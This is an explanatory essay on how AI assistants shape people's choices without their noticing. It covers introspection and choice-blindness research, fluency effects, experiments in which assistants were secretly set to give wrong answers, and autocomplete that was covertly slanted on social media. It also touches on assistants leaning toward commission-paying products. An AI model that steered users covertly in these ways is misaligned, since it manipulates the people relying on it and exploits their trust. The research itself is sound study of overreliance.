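# How AI assistants shape human decisions without being noticed

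## How a choice can be shaped without being forced

AI assistants are programs that answer questions, give advice, draft text or carry out work for a person. They range from email autocomplete to agents, which take many steps on their own towards a goal someone has set. People consult assistants about purchases, awkward messages, job applications and statistical analyses, and usually make the final decision themselves. Researchers have begun to measure how far the assistant's contribution still determines that decision, and whether people can tell when it does.

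Suppose someone asks an assistant for three laptops under $900 that would suit a student. A large shop might stock forty, but the assistant names three, and the buyer never learns that most of the others exist. The assistant also chooses which laptop to list first and how to describe each one in a line. It could describe the same machine as "light enough to carry all day, with a modest screen" or as "dim screen, though easy to carry". It then says that the first laptop is the best pick because students need battery life above all. The buyer agrees that battery life matters and orders the first laptop. Nobody forced this choice, since the buyer could have asked for ten more options or gone to the shop.

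The option set is the group of alternatives a person considers, here three laptops out of forty. Framing is how someone describes, orders and justifies those options. A default is the option that takes effect if the person does nothing. For example, an assistant with access to a shopping account might order the top laptop unless the buyer objects within the hour. A nudge is a change in how a choice is presented that steers people in a predictable direction but leaves every option open and about as easy to take as before. Defaults and ordering are the standard examples of nudges. A shortened option set fits the definition less well because, although the other thirty-seven laptops are still on sale, a buyer who has never heard of them is unlikely to choose one.

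Most of this helps the buyer, who asked for three laptops because forty is too many, and some laptop has to come first on any list. An assistant that gives useful advice will also have a lean, meaning an option or position it favours, whether through its maker's instructions, through training or by chance. A lean towards the better laptop helps the buyer, but a lean towards the one with the highest sales commission can produce a list that looks the same.

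Overt control removes or penalises options in a way the person can see, as when an employer's purchasing system blocks every laptop but one. Hidden influence leaves every option open but works partly because the person does not notice it. Philosophers disagree about where persuasion turns into manipulation, but researchers can run the experiments without settling that, as long as it is clear what the person failed to notice.

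### Three things a person can fail to notice

The laptop buyer may not know that the assistant leans toward one laptop, and may read its list as a neutral survey of the market. Or the buyer may know about the lean, perhaps from a "sponsored" label, but not realise that it changed their choice, because they feel sure they would have bought that laptop anyway. Or the buyer may forget where their reasons came from. A week later, "I wanted the battery life" feels like a preference they had before the conversation, though they picked it up during it.

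A study can show any one of these without the others. If people's choices shift with the assistant's lean, the study has shown influence, but not whether anyone noticed it. An experiment on property prices, described in The Transmitter, separates the two. Researchers gave estate agents and undergraduates listings with manipulated prices. The agents averaged seven to nine years of experience, yet the listed price influenced their valuations as strongly as it did the students'. The students admitted that the price had influenced them, while the agents largely denied it and credited the property's features, the neighbourhood and their professional judgment. The agents could see the price on the listing, but they missed its effect on them or would not concede it.

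### How well people explain their own choices

Long before AI assistants existed, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) questioned people's accounts of their own reasons. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, they argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgments. Some people they described did not know that something had influenced them, some did not know that their response had changed, and others knew about both the influence and the response but not that one had affected the other.

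They found their best-known evidence in a shop, more or less by accident, after failing to influence shoppers with the smell of garments. They laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings and asked 52 passers-by which was of the best quality and why. Shoppers preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, but none mentioned position as a reason. When the interviewers asked directly whether position might have mattered, virtually all denied it, "usually with a worried glance at the interviewer".

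In another of their studies, 81 students memorised pairs of words, some of which the researchers had picked to prompt particular answers later. A student who had learned "ocean-moon" was more likely to answer "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. Across eight such cues, learning the pairs raised the share of students giving the target answer from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the pairs, yet they almost never gave the pairs as a reason for their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mother used it.

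Nisbett and Wilson relied on an earlier experiment by Bem and McConnell to show that people can change their minds without noticing. Participants wrote essays against their own views, believing they had freely agreed to, and their attitudes moved towards what they had written. Bem and McConnell then asked them what they had thought a week before. Those whose attitudes had shifted said they had held the new view all along, while a control group recalled their old opinions accurately.

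People readily explain their judgments even if they cannot see what caused them. Nisbett and Wilson's explanation is that people consult a general theory of what causes such judgments and report whatever fits. In one test, 152 students read an upsetting passage from the novel *Rabbit, Run*, some of them without a paragraph about a messy crib. Cutting the paragraph made no detectable difference to the passage's emotional impact. Yet 86% of those who had read it said it had increased the impact, and students who had not read it predicted almost exactly the same. Those who had read the paragraph described its effect no more accurately than those who were guessing. On this theory, people report a real influence correctly when it is conspicuous and sounds like a sensible cause, so a laptop buyer would be more likely to mention the laptop's battery life than the fact that it came first in a list.

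Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged several weaknesses in their work. They had looked for situations where they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions about what would sway people were no better than their subjects'. Some shoppers may have denied the effect of position because they did not want to look foolish. The cues may also have been only one cause among several, so a participant who named something else was not exactly mistaken. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) later raised a philosophical objection. It argues that sceptics have confused the causes of a decision with the process of deciding, and that the stocking study tests only whether people know the causes. That may well defend introspection as philosophers understand it, but the cause is what matters in the laptop buyer's case.

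Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, tested whether people notice when they are given something other than what they chose. They showed 120 people fifteen pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. On some trials the experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons. On three of the fifteen trials he used sleight of hand to hand over the rejected photograph instead. Participants noticed 46 of the 354 swaps (13%) at the time, and counting everything they said afterwards raised the figure to no more than 26%. They missed swaps between dissimilar faces about as often as swaps between similar ones.

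The researchers call this choice blindness. Three raters who did not know which trials involved a swap scored the explanations for emotion, detail and certainty. They found no difference between reasons for real choices and reasons for choices the person had never made. Some explanations cited features that only the substituted face had. Hall et al. (2010), in *Magic at the Marketplace*, repeated the trick with jam and tea, and participants detected no more than a third of the swaps. They detected no more than half even when the swap was between cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit jam.

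But these experimenters counted a swap as noticed only if the participant spoke up. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, ran a computerised version with 64 people and measured their pupils, which widen with surprise. The pupils widened on swapped trials whether or not the person reported anything, and participants often turned out to have detected swaps they had not mentioned. The researchers conclude that choice blindness is largely a reluctance to report. That seems too strong, because a wider pupil shows that something registered but not that the person knew what had happened. Participants also picked out the swapped trials from memory only after the experimenters had told them about the trick.

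Still, the criticism that people notice more swaps than they report is justified. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, a replication with 32 people in Singapore, found that participants flagged only 16.9% of swaps as they happened, and that twelve of the 32 flagged at least one. Another twelve came forward when the researchers asked afterwards, in general terms, whether there had been any problems, bringing the total to three quarters of the participants. The 13% in the original study is therefore best read as a minimum. The fluent reasons participants gave are harder to explain away, because even someone who noticed the swap and politely justified the wrong face was giving reasons that had nothing to do with their choice.

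The strongest evidence that people do know what drives their choices comes from *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025). Participants made 100 choices between two rental homes or two films that differed on nine attributes, such as a home's size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. They then reported how much weight they had given each attribute, and the researchers compared those reports with the weights that best fitted their actual choices. Averaged across participants, the correlation was 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes and 0.57 in the study of films (1 would be perfect agreement). People also judged their own weights more accurately than outside observers who had seen every choice they made, so they were not just inferring their reasons from their own behaviour.

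This is a better method than asking shoppers about stockings, and its results weaken the claim that people are strangers to their own minds. The two bodies of work may be compatible if people tend to confabulate about decisions they had little reason for in the first place, an idea developed in *People confabulate with high confidence*. Someone who barely prefers one face to another has little to remember. But the participants in the rental study were also reporting on attributes shown on the screen. A laptop buyer could pass the same test by correctly reporting that battery life decided the purchase, without knowing why battery life had come to matter so much or why only three laptops were offered.

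### Measuring an influence that people do not report

Suppose 80% of buyers take the laptop the assistant recommends. The assistant may have persuaded them, or it may have recommended the laptop most of them would have bought anyway. Researchers cannot tell which is true from watching the buyers or, given the evidence above, from asking them.

The standard solution is to assign the lean at random. A researcher prepares two versions of the assistant, one that favours laptop A and one that favours laptop B, and flips a coin for each participant without telling them. The coin has nothing to do with what anyone wants, so in a large enough sample the two groups start out much alike, and a big difference in what they buy must come from the lean. Write pA for the share who choose laptop A when the assistant favours A, and pB for the share who choose that same laptop A when the assistant favours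 B. Then:

lean effect = pA − pB

If, hypothetically, 80% of people choose laptop A when the assistant favours it and 30% choose it when the assistant favours laptop B, the lean effect is 50 percentage points.

Researchers often report a different figure, the share of people who went with whatever the assistant favoured. When half the participants get each lean, the two figures are tied together. People in the first group follow the lean by choosing A, and people in the second follow it by choosing B, which a share of 1 − pB do. The average of the two is:

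share following the lean = ½ × pA + ½ × (1 − pB) = ½ + (lean effect ÷ 2)

With the invented numbers, the following rate is 50% plus 25%, or 75%. Counting the buyers gives the same answer, since 80 of the first hundred and 70 of the second follow the lean, which makes 150 of 200. The formula also explains why a following rate can make an assistant's influence seem larger than it is, since the rate would be 50% even if the assistant had no influence. In a real study, *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin set an AI agent's lean by coin flip and found an effect of 72 points among professional analysts, who followed the lean 86% of the time.

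Individual buyers also have trouble spotting the effect. If nobody reacts against the assistant by choosing the opposite, then out of every 100 buyers, 30 would choose laptop A whichever one the assistant favours, 20 would choose B either way, and 50 would choose the one it favours. When the assistant favours A, 80 people buy A, and all 80 can say that they liked it best. Fifty of them would have bought B if the coin had landed the other way, but nothing in the purchase itself shows which fifty.

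The lean effect doesn't measure what people would have chosen with no lean. To find that out, the researcher needs a third group, with a neutral assistant or none. If 60% of that group chose laptop A, then favouring A added 20 points and favouring B took away 30.

The researcher asks about awareness only after people have made their choices, with a separate question for each kind of not noticing. To learn whether people saw that the assistant favored an option, the researcher asks them to describe the advice. To learn whether they think it changed their choice, the researcher asks what they would have chosen without the assistant and compares their answers with the measured effect. To trace their reasons, the researcher can ask them to justify the choice in their own words and compare that with what the assistant wrote.

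The wording and order of the questions affect what people report. An open question may miss people who noticed an influence but saw no reason to mention it, as the Singapore replication suggests. A pointed question can suggest an influence to people who hadn't noticed one. When Nisbett and Wilson asked their students directly whether the memorised word pairs had affected their answers, about a third said yes, but these reports bore little relation to the pairs' actual effect. For some target words, none of the students who had been influenced said so. For another, 2.44 times as many students reported an influence as had actually been influenced.

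## Why fluent and confident answers are checked less

A laptop buyer can check an assistant's advice by reading a few reviews or asking what it left out, but people tend to do this only when something seems off. Scrutiny is the effort a person puts into checking an answer or looking for alternatives before accepting it, and a fluent, confident answer gives people little reason to make that effort. Psychologists were studying this habit decades before AI assistants existed, and some of their findings have held up well, though one of the most famous has not.

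### How easy reading turns into belief

Processing fluency is how easy a text or idea feels to take in. Clear print, rhyme and having encountered the claim before all raise it. According to the theory, readers feel this ease, usually without noticing what caused it, and treat it as information about the claim. A claim that is easy to take in seems familiar, and readers infer from this that it is probably true. Because nothing prompts doubt, they stop looking for objections sooner than they would with an awkward sentence. Schwarz (2018), in *Of fluency, beauty, and truth*, describes such judgments as inferences from metacognitive experiences, which are feelings about how one's own thinking is going.

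In *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) tested whether people are more likely to judge a statement true when it is easier to read. They showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" on a white screen, half about well-known cities and half about obscure ones. Some statements appeared in blue or red, which stood out, and others in green, yellow or light blue, which were harder to read. The students judged the harder statements true about as often as chance and the easier ones true more often than chance, although the colour had no bearing on whether a statement was true.

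The effect was small, though. Silva, Garcia-Marques and Mello (2015), in *The differential effects of fluency due to repetition*, put it at d = 0.13, where d is the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. On a rating scale, that would mean a randomly chosen easy statement seems truer than a randomly chosen hard one about 54 times in 100, rather than the 50 expected by chance. Other experiments with contrast or lettering have produced values from 0.12 to 1.65, too wide a range to inspire much confidence. In two later online studies, reported in *Revisiting the Effect of Discrepant Perceptual Fluency on Truth Judgments*, participants read the high-contrast statements faster, so the colours had made reading easier, but they did not believe those statements any more than the others.

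The evidence for repetition is much better. People rate a statement as truer when they have seen it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. Researchers typically show people a list of plausible claims, such as that the capybara is the largest marsupial (it is a rodent), and later ask them to rate a mixture of old and new ones. Silva and colleagues cite a pooled effect of d = 0.49, which by the same conversion means that people rate a repeated statement as truer than a new one about 64 times in 100. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) covers 182 studies with 31,184 participants.

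Studies of repetition also provide the best evidence on whether people stop searching early. Psychologists can model a true-or-false judgment as evidence building up until the person reaches a verdict. In *Cognitive processes underlying the repetition-based truth effect*, researchers fitted such a model to people's response times. Participants read repeated items faster and started out closer to "true". When the researchers counted reading time as part of the decision, evidence for "true" also seemed to build up faster. Someone who starts closer to a verdict and moves towards it faster has less time to think of an objection.

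The effect disappears when people concentrate on whether claims are accurate. Bell, Nadarevic and colleagues (2025) found this in *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust*, whether participants had seen a little advertising or a lot. People can evidently set the feeling aside if they have a reason to.

### Why good prose used to mean more

Trusting what feels easy can be reasonable, and Silva and colleagues collect several arguments for it. People mostly tell each other things they believe, and a fact has many false versions but only one true version, so anyone who listens for long enough should hear the true one more often. People also recognise true statements faster than false ones. Pantazi and colleagues likewise describe belief as the efficient default where most information is accurate, but add that people tend to keep believing information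 even after someone has told them it is wrong.

Until recently, good writing was also a sign, on average, that the writer knew the subject. Someone had to take the trouble to write a clear page on how laptop batteries age, and that person usually knew about batteries. Writers who didn't know the subject tended to reveal it through vagueness or a misused term. There were exceptions, since advertisers and con artists have always been able to write well and plenty of experts can't.

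A language model produces equally good prose whether its answer is right or invented, and at almost no cost. A clue is only worth something if it turns up more often with right answers than with wrong ones, as a standard rule of probability makes explicit:

odds of being right after reading = odds before × (share of right answers that read well ÷ share of wrong answers that read well)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80% of people's right answers are well written and only 40% of their wrong ones are. The ratio is 2, so a reader who began at even odds should think a well-written answer twice as likely to be right as wrong. If an assistant writes well in 99% of its right answers and 99% of its wrong ones, the ratio is 1 and good writing should not change the reader's estimate. The assistant may still deserve trust because it is usually right, but a reader who relies on the quality of the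 prose to spot wrong answers can't spot the assistant's that way.

People can learn to treat fluency as a sign that a statement is false. Silva and colleagues describe an experiment in which a psychologist gave participants obvious statements to judge and told them after each one whether they had been correct. All the true statements were in faint colours and all the false ones in bold colours. Afterwards, participants judged faint statements truer even when they had no idea of the answer. Silva and colleagues repeated the exercise with 45 students and found that the link between repetition and truth was harder to reverse than the link between colour and truth, perhaps because people have a lifetime's experience of the first. Users may therefore learn to trust polished answers less, but the students had 60 easy examples with instant feedback, while someone who asks an assistant about laptops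 may never find out that the answer was wrong.

### Length, tone and coherence

An answer can also persuade by being long, sounding certain or being coherent. These cues are easy to confuse with fluency, but the two don't always occur together. A dense legal argument, for example, may be coherent but hard to read.

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), 301 people judged how likely a language model's answers were to be correct. The questions came from exams and trivia, and the answers came from three models that are now well out of date (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o). The researchers picked questions across the whole range from easy to hard for each model, so the models got only 50% to 63% right. Participants saw the question, the answer and the model's explanation, but not the model's own confidence, meaning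 the probability it had internally assigned to the answer.

The model's hidden probabilities were fairly good at separating right answers from wrong ones. For a right answer and a wrong answer picked at random, the model had given the right one the higher probability 75% to 78% of the time. Participants who read the explanations rated the right answer as more likely to be correct 59% or 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. On the exam questions, they also generally overestimated the models' accuracy.

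In a second experiment, with 179 of the participants, the researchers varied how sure each explanation sounded and how long it was. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. The shortest version was a single sentence of about nine words stating the answer and how sure the model was of it. Participants trusted short explanations more than the single sentence, and long ones most. But longer explanations did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. They rated the right answer higher 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% with the single sentence, a difference small enough to be chance.

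People may have taken length as a sign that the model knew the subject, as they might with a human writer who took the trouble to explain. Ease of reading is a less likely explanation, since nine words are easier to read than 115.

Tone had a strong effect too. People were most confident in answers worded with "I am sure", less confident with "I am somewhat sure", and much less confident again with "I am not sure". In cases where the wording happened to match the model's own confidence, participants judged the answers' reliability noticeably better. Their own answers to the exam questions did not improve, however, because most lacked the knowledge to correct an answer they doubted. They agreed with the model in 82% of responses. When they disagreed, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions.

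Coherence is how well the parts of an answer agree with each other. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues treat inconsistencies, separately from explanations and sources, as something that may affect whether users rely on a wrong answer. A contradiction is a good reason to check an answer again, and readers can spot one without knowing anything about the subject. But many wrong answers contain no contradiction. If an assistant recommends a laptop on the assumption that students need battery life above all, the rest of its argument can follow logically, and a buyer who checks only for consistency will find no problem even if the assumption is wrong.

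### Does harder reading make people think harder?

For several years psychologists thought they had shown that difficulty increases scrutiny, as one would expect if ease reduces it. In 2007 Alter, Oppenheimer, Epley and Eyre gave 40 Princeton students the Cognitive Reflection Test, three short problems that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known problem, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Most people think of 10 cents for the ball, but the correct answer is 5 cents, because a 10-cent ball would make the bat $1.10 and the total $1.20.

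Half the students got the test in a normal font and averaged 1.90 correct answers out of three. The other half got it in a hard-to-read font and averaged 2.45. The researchers suggested that these students had thought more carefully because they mistook the difficulty of reading the problems for difficulty in the problems themselves. The result was easy to explain and apply, and it appeared in more than 130 academic articles and at least three bestselling books.

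Meyer, Frederick and colleagues (2015), in *Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems*, pooled the original experiment with 16 attempts to repeat it, with 7,367 participants in total. People averaged 1.43 correct answers with the normal font and 1.42 with the difficult one. Of the 17 experiments, only the original found a significant benefit from the difficult font. The 95% range for the pooled effect ran from 0.06 fewer correct answers to 0.05 more, which rules out anything but a trivial effect.

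They also found that the original effect came entirely from one problem, about machines making widgets, which 16 of the 20 students with the difficult font solved, compared with only 4 of the 20 with the normal font. Among 300 other Princeton students, half solved it, so the normal-font group had apparently been unlucky. If that group had done as well as the other Princeton students, the original result would not have been significant.

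Some of the original researchers replied that a difficult font might help only people able to solve the problems in the first place. Meyer and colleagues tested this several ways and found no benefit among Yale undergraduates. They also found none among 2,145 people who went on to solve all three problems after a hint that the tempting answers were wrong, which showed that they had been able to solve them all along. Sirota, Theodoropoulou and Juanchich (2020), in *Disfluent fonts do not help people to solve math and non-math problems*, later found no benefit either, regardless of participants' skill with numbers.

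Related findings have also replicated poorly. In *The Moses illusion*, Song and Schwarz (2008) asked questions such as how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, and reported that people were more likely to notice the error (it was Noah) when the question was in a hard-to-read font. Meyer and Frederick could not reproduce that result. They did reproduce a font effect on football bets, but it was tiny and disappeared when they reworded the question.

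People take slightly longer to finish the test when it is in a difficult font, about 53 seconds instead of 50. They probably spend the extra time reading rather than thinking harder. In one experiment, people's pupils, which usually widen when they think hard, did not widen, and in another, people were no less confident in their answers. Several groups have found that difficult fonts help people remember what they read, but others have not.

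Repetition makes claims seem truer, legibility may do so a little, and awkward text does not make people reason better. An assistant that wrote badly on purpose would slow its users by a few seconds and probably not make them check its answers more closely. This is one reason designers have turned to forced pauses instead. The fluency effects that hold up are also fairly modest, and they look too small to explain on their own what happens when people solve the same sort of puzzle with an AI assistant.

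### An assistant secretly set to be wrong

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, published their predictions in advance and then ran three experiments with 1,372 participants. Participants answered seven questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, for a total of 9,593 attempts. Most had a chat window running GPT-4o next to the question. They could consult it as much as they liked or ignore it, and they typed in their own final answer.

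For each question, the assistant had hidden instructions, chosen at random, to give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one. Either way, it added a short explanation and sounded confident. This is the coin flip from the laptop example, with the correct answer in place of laptop A and the tempting one in place of laptop B.

In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, 359 people took part in a laboratory, 121 of them without an assistant. The others consulted their assistant on a little over half the questions. They followed its answer 92.7% of the time when it was right and 79.8% of the time when it was wrong. People without an assistant got 45.8% of the questions right. People with one got 71.0% right when it was set to be correct, a gain of 25 points, and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong, a loss of 14 (Shaw and Nave round the loss to 15 in their summary). These scores include questions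 on which people never opened the chat. The lean effect, which is the difference between the scores with a correct assistant and a wrong one, was 39.5 points.

Participants with an assistant were also more confident in their answers, rating their confidence at 77.0 out of 100 on average, compared with 65.3 for people working alone. Those who happened to get more wrong answers from the assistant were not significantly less confident than those who got fewer.

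The second experiment gave 228 of its 485 participants a 30-second limit for each question. On a single question without the assistant, the time limit cut the share of correct answers from 46.9% to 32.6%, partly because the researchers counted running out of time as a wrong answer. Among people who opened the chat at least twice, those under time pressure got 71.3% right when the assistant was correct, which is better than unhurried people did on their own. When the assistant was wrong, they got 12.1% right. They followed its bad advice about as often as everyone else (72.3% against 74.6%), but were worse at finding the right answer once they had rejected the assistant's.

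In the third experiment, with 450 people online, Shaw and Nave tried to make participants more careful. Some of them earned 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned right after each question whether they had got it right. When the assistant was wrong, these participants rejected its answer 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% for the rest. They also followed its correct answers slightly more often, so they had not simply become suspicious of everything it said. Because payment and feedback were always given together, it is unclear which of them caused the difference.

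The percentages of correct answers in the first and third experiments were as follows.

| Condition | No assistant | Assistant right | Assistant wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8 | 71.0 | 31.5 |
| Third experiment, no payment or feedback | 42.4 | 68.5 | 30.7 |
| Third experiment, payment and feedback | 64.2 | 81.0 | 45.5 |

Shaw and Nave read the bottom row as partial success because people did better in every column. But payment and feedback helped people working without an assistant even more. Compared with working alone, a wrong assistant lowered scores by about 12 points without payment or feedback and by about 19 points with them. Participants who got payment and feedback tried harder and rejected more bad advice, but they still accepted the assistant's wrong answer more than half the time, and they would have answered more questions correctly on their own. The exact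 size of the change is uncertain because the figures for working alone in this experiment rest on one question per person, but there is no sign that incentives reduced the harm.

Some people were much more susceptible than others, and trust in AI was the most consistent predictor. In the first experiment, a score one standard deviation higher on a short trust questionnaire went with odds of following a wrong answer about 3.5 times as high. Someone who would otherwise follow 80% of wrong answers would follow about 93%. A score one standard deviation higher on a two-minute test of fluid intelligence, the ability to reason through unfamiliar problems, would lower that person's rate from 80% to about 48%. The link with trust appeared again in the second experiment, but the link with intelligence reappeared only when the researchers pooled all three experiments. People who enjoy effortful thinking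 also lost less accuracy when the assistant was wrong.

### Is it surrender?

Shaw and Nave observed people adopting AI answers with minimal scrutiny in place of their own reasoning, which they call cognitive surrender. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, where someone hands over part of a task but stays in charge of it, as with a calculator. Automation researchers had already described a similar tendency called automation bias, in which people miss a problem because a machine didn't flag it, or act on a machine's recommendation despite evidence against it. Shaw and Nave say automation bias concerns particular errors, whereas surrender is a broader state in which people stop deliberating.

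The most neutral term is overreliance, which means accepting an assistant's output when it is wrong. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) lists experiments on how people respond to wrong AI output in settings including nutrition, medical searches and mazes. The term surrender also makes a claim about what people were thinking, but Shaw and Nave mainly measured what people did. They counted a trial as surrender if someone consulted the assistant, got a wrong answer and gave that answer. By this definition, people surrendered on 73.2% of the trials where they consulted the assistant and it was wrong. They rejected its answer and found the right one on 19.7%, and rejected it but were still wrong on 7.1%.

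The assistant's wrong answer was always the one that tempts people anyway, so someone who thought about the bat and ball, arrived at 10 cents and then saw the assistant agree would count as having surrendered. The published figures allow a rough correction. In the first experiment, a wrong assistant lowered accuracy by 14.3 points across all questions, but people opened the chat on only 52.8% of them. If the assistant made no difference where nobody opened it, the whole loss falls on the questions where people did, which works out to about 27 points (14.3 ÷ 0.528). So for every 100 times people consulted a wrong assistant, they followed it 80 times and lost about 27 answers they would have got right, which is still a lot of harm but about a third of what the 80% figure suggests. In most of the other cases where they followed it, they would have been wrong without it.

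Participants chose when to consult the assistant, but on average they don't seem to have done so only when they were stuck. If they had, following it would have lost them few correct answers. A correct assistant added 25.2 points on average, or about 46 points on the questions where people opened the chat, and brought their accuracy on those questions to roughly 93%. They would therefore have got around 46% of those questions right by themselves, which is almost exactly what people with no assistant scored.

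*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 people answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in an Italian cartoon. They could always say they didn't know. The questions were chosen because the AI assistant, Step 3.5 Flash, nearly always got them wrong. In the first experiment, participants said they didn't know 36% of the time without AI and 6% of the time when they could ask for its advice. In the last, the advice appeared without participants asking for it, and that rate fell from 35% to 1%, while the share of correct answers fell from 27% to 7%.

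Some participants in that last experiment gained 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and neither gained nor lost money for answering "I don't know". They chose "I don't know" 39% of the time without advice and 7% with it. The payments raised the share of correct answers among people with advice from 7% to 14%, but people without advice got 27% right. At these rates, people lost an average of about 6.5 cents a question with advice and less than a cent without it.

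### When deferring makes sense

These people may have behaved reasonably. Shaw and Nave say that surrender is "not inherently irrational", because deferring to a source that is usually better than oneself can be the best policy available. Their participants had a well-known AI model to help with puzzles that most people get wrong, and no reason to suspect that anyone had rigged it.

Even the rigged assistant helped, because it was right about half the time. In the first experiment, people with access to it averaged roughly 51% correct, compared with 46% for people without it. The gain was similar in the second experiment, with or without the time limit. It disappeared in the third when people received payment and feedback, presumably because they did well enough alone that an assistant with about 50% accuracy could add little. An ordinary assistant that usually gets such puzzles right would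 have helped far more.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that their results cannot reflect sensible delegation because the advice was usually wrong, but their participants couldn't know it was wrong. When the researchers tried the same questions on leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, those models often got all but the hardest one right, so someone used to a good assistant might reasonably have expected a good answer.

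People's increased confidence is harder to justify than their decision to follow the assistant. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, access to the assistant raised average accuracy by about 5 points and average confidence by nearly 12. In one of the film experiments, confidence rose from 30 to 76 out of 100 while accuracy fell from 28% to 10%. A person can sensibly follow an adviser and still remember that the answer came from someone else and might be wrong. These participants seem to have adopted the assistant's apparent certainty along with its answer.

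The participants who got feedback are a further problem for the defence. They learned after every question whether they had been right, so they could see that following the assistant sometimes went badly, yet they still accepted 58% of its wrong answers. But they had the assistant for only six questions and it was wrong on about half, so on average they would have seen at most three wrong answers, which is little evidence that a trusted tool has become unreliable.

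People also do not defer to just anyone. Marcoccia and colleagues note that people normally give advice too little weight, moving only about a third of the way towards an adviser's view when moving halfway would serve them better. Shaw and Nave cite research in which people abandoned an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, and other research in which they preferred algorithms to human judgment on structured tasks. People may expect a computer to do better than they would on questions such as a logic puzzle or an obscure fact about a film.

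Puzzles also differ from most of the decisions people bring to an assistant. Anyone who suspects the answer of 10 cents can add up the bat and the ball and find the error in a few seconds. No such check exists for choosing between two good laptops, or for the judgment calls that expert analysts make. People may hold on to their own views more firmly when a decision involves taste or expertise, or they may follow an assistant more readily because nothing can prove it wrong. Shaw and Nave's participants also encountered the assistant only once, so the experiments provide little evidence about people who have used one for months and know how it tends to behave.

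The experiments don't establish how much fluency has to do with people checking answers less. Shaw and Nave believe that fluent, confident output lowers people's guard, and they may be right, but their studies didn't vary fluency. Right and wrong answers came from the same chat window in the same assured style, and nobody received the same polished answer from a stranger. The studies did measure trust in AI and found that it mattered a great deal. Marcoccia and colleagues are more cautious about their own results, listing three explanations they cannot tell apart: trust, fluency, and the possibility that committing to an answer feels easier when it is already there.

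The older research suggests that fluency is the smaller part of why people follow an assistant. Fluency's effects on belief range from doubtful to moderate, whereas among people who consulted Shaw and Nave's assistant, the share of correct answers fell by about 74 percentage points when the assistant was wrong instead of right. People probably followed it mainly because they expected an AI to be right about this kind of question, and the smooth explanation gave them no reason to think again. To test this, researchers would have to vary the writing and the supposed source separately, giving some people a polished answer attributed to a stranger and others a halting one attributed to an AI.

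## Writing with an autocomplete that takes sides

Nobody can mark an opinion right or wrong like an answer to the bat-and-ball problem. If a person writes an essay on the death penalty with an assistant's help and ends up more opposed to it than before, they may have changed their mind by thinking the issue through. Researchers therefore assign the assistant's lean at random, as in the laptop example, and compare the groups' opinions afterwards.

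Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, were the first to show that this could happen on a public issue. They gave 1,506 people in the United States a page made to look like a Reddit discussion and asked them to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. A control group of 507 wrote in a plain text box. The other 999 had an autocomplete. About a second and a half after they stopped typing, a suggestion of at least two sentences began to appear in grey after their last word, letter by letter. They could press tab to accept it word by word, ask for another suggestion, or ignore it and keep typing.

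The grey text came from GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. Depending on the participant's group, the software added a hidden instruction to explain why social media is good for society or why it is bad. When people argued firmly for the other side, the model's suggestions took that side too, so the researchers had to insert a second hidden instruction just before the participant's latest sentence. With both instructions in place, judges classed 86% of the complete sentences the model suggested as supporting the intended side, but only 62% of the endings it suggested for sentences people had already begun.

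### The essays and the survey afterwards

A panel of 500 judges labelled the essays sentence by sentence. In the control group, 28% of sentences argued that social media is good for society and 38% that it is bad. The researchers estimated that people with either the favourable or the critical assistant were about twice as likely as the control group to argue for the view their assistant promoted.

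Participants still did most of the writing. On average, they wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggested text, combined their own words with the assistant's in 25%, and accepted 11.5% entirely from the assistant. About a quarter of participants accepted no suggestions, while one in ten used the assistant's text for more than three-quarters of their post.

Paid participants have a reason to accept suggestions just to finish quickly, and the slant was stronger in essays written in under 160 seconds. On a scale from −1 (bad for society) to 1 (good), those essays differed from the control group's by 0.38, compared with 0.20 for essays that took four to six minutes. Haste may explain some of the effect, but the comparison is loose because accepting suggestions also saves time.

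An essay containing a slanted assistant's sentences can be expected to lean the same way, but participants' own views of social media also shifted in a survey after the writing task. In the control group, 35% said social media was good for society and 33% said it was not. Among people who had written with the favourable assistant, 45% said it was good. The favourable assistant shifted answers by d = 0.22, and the critical one shifted them in the other direction by d = 0.19. Both shifts are less than half the size of the effect on the essays, which was about d = 0.5, so people evidently wrote some things they did not come to believe.

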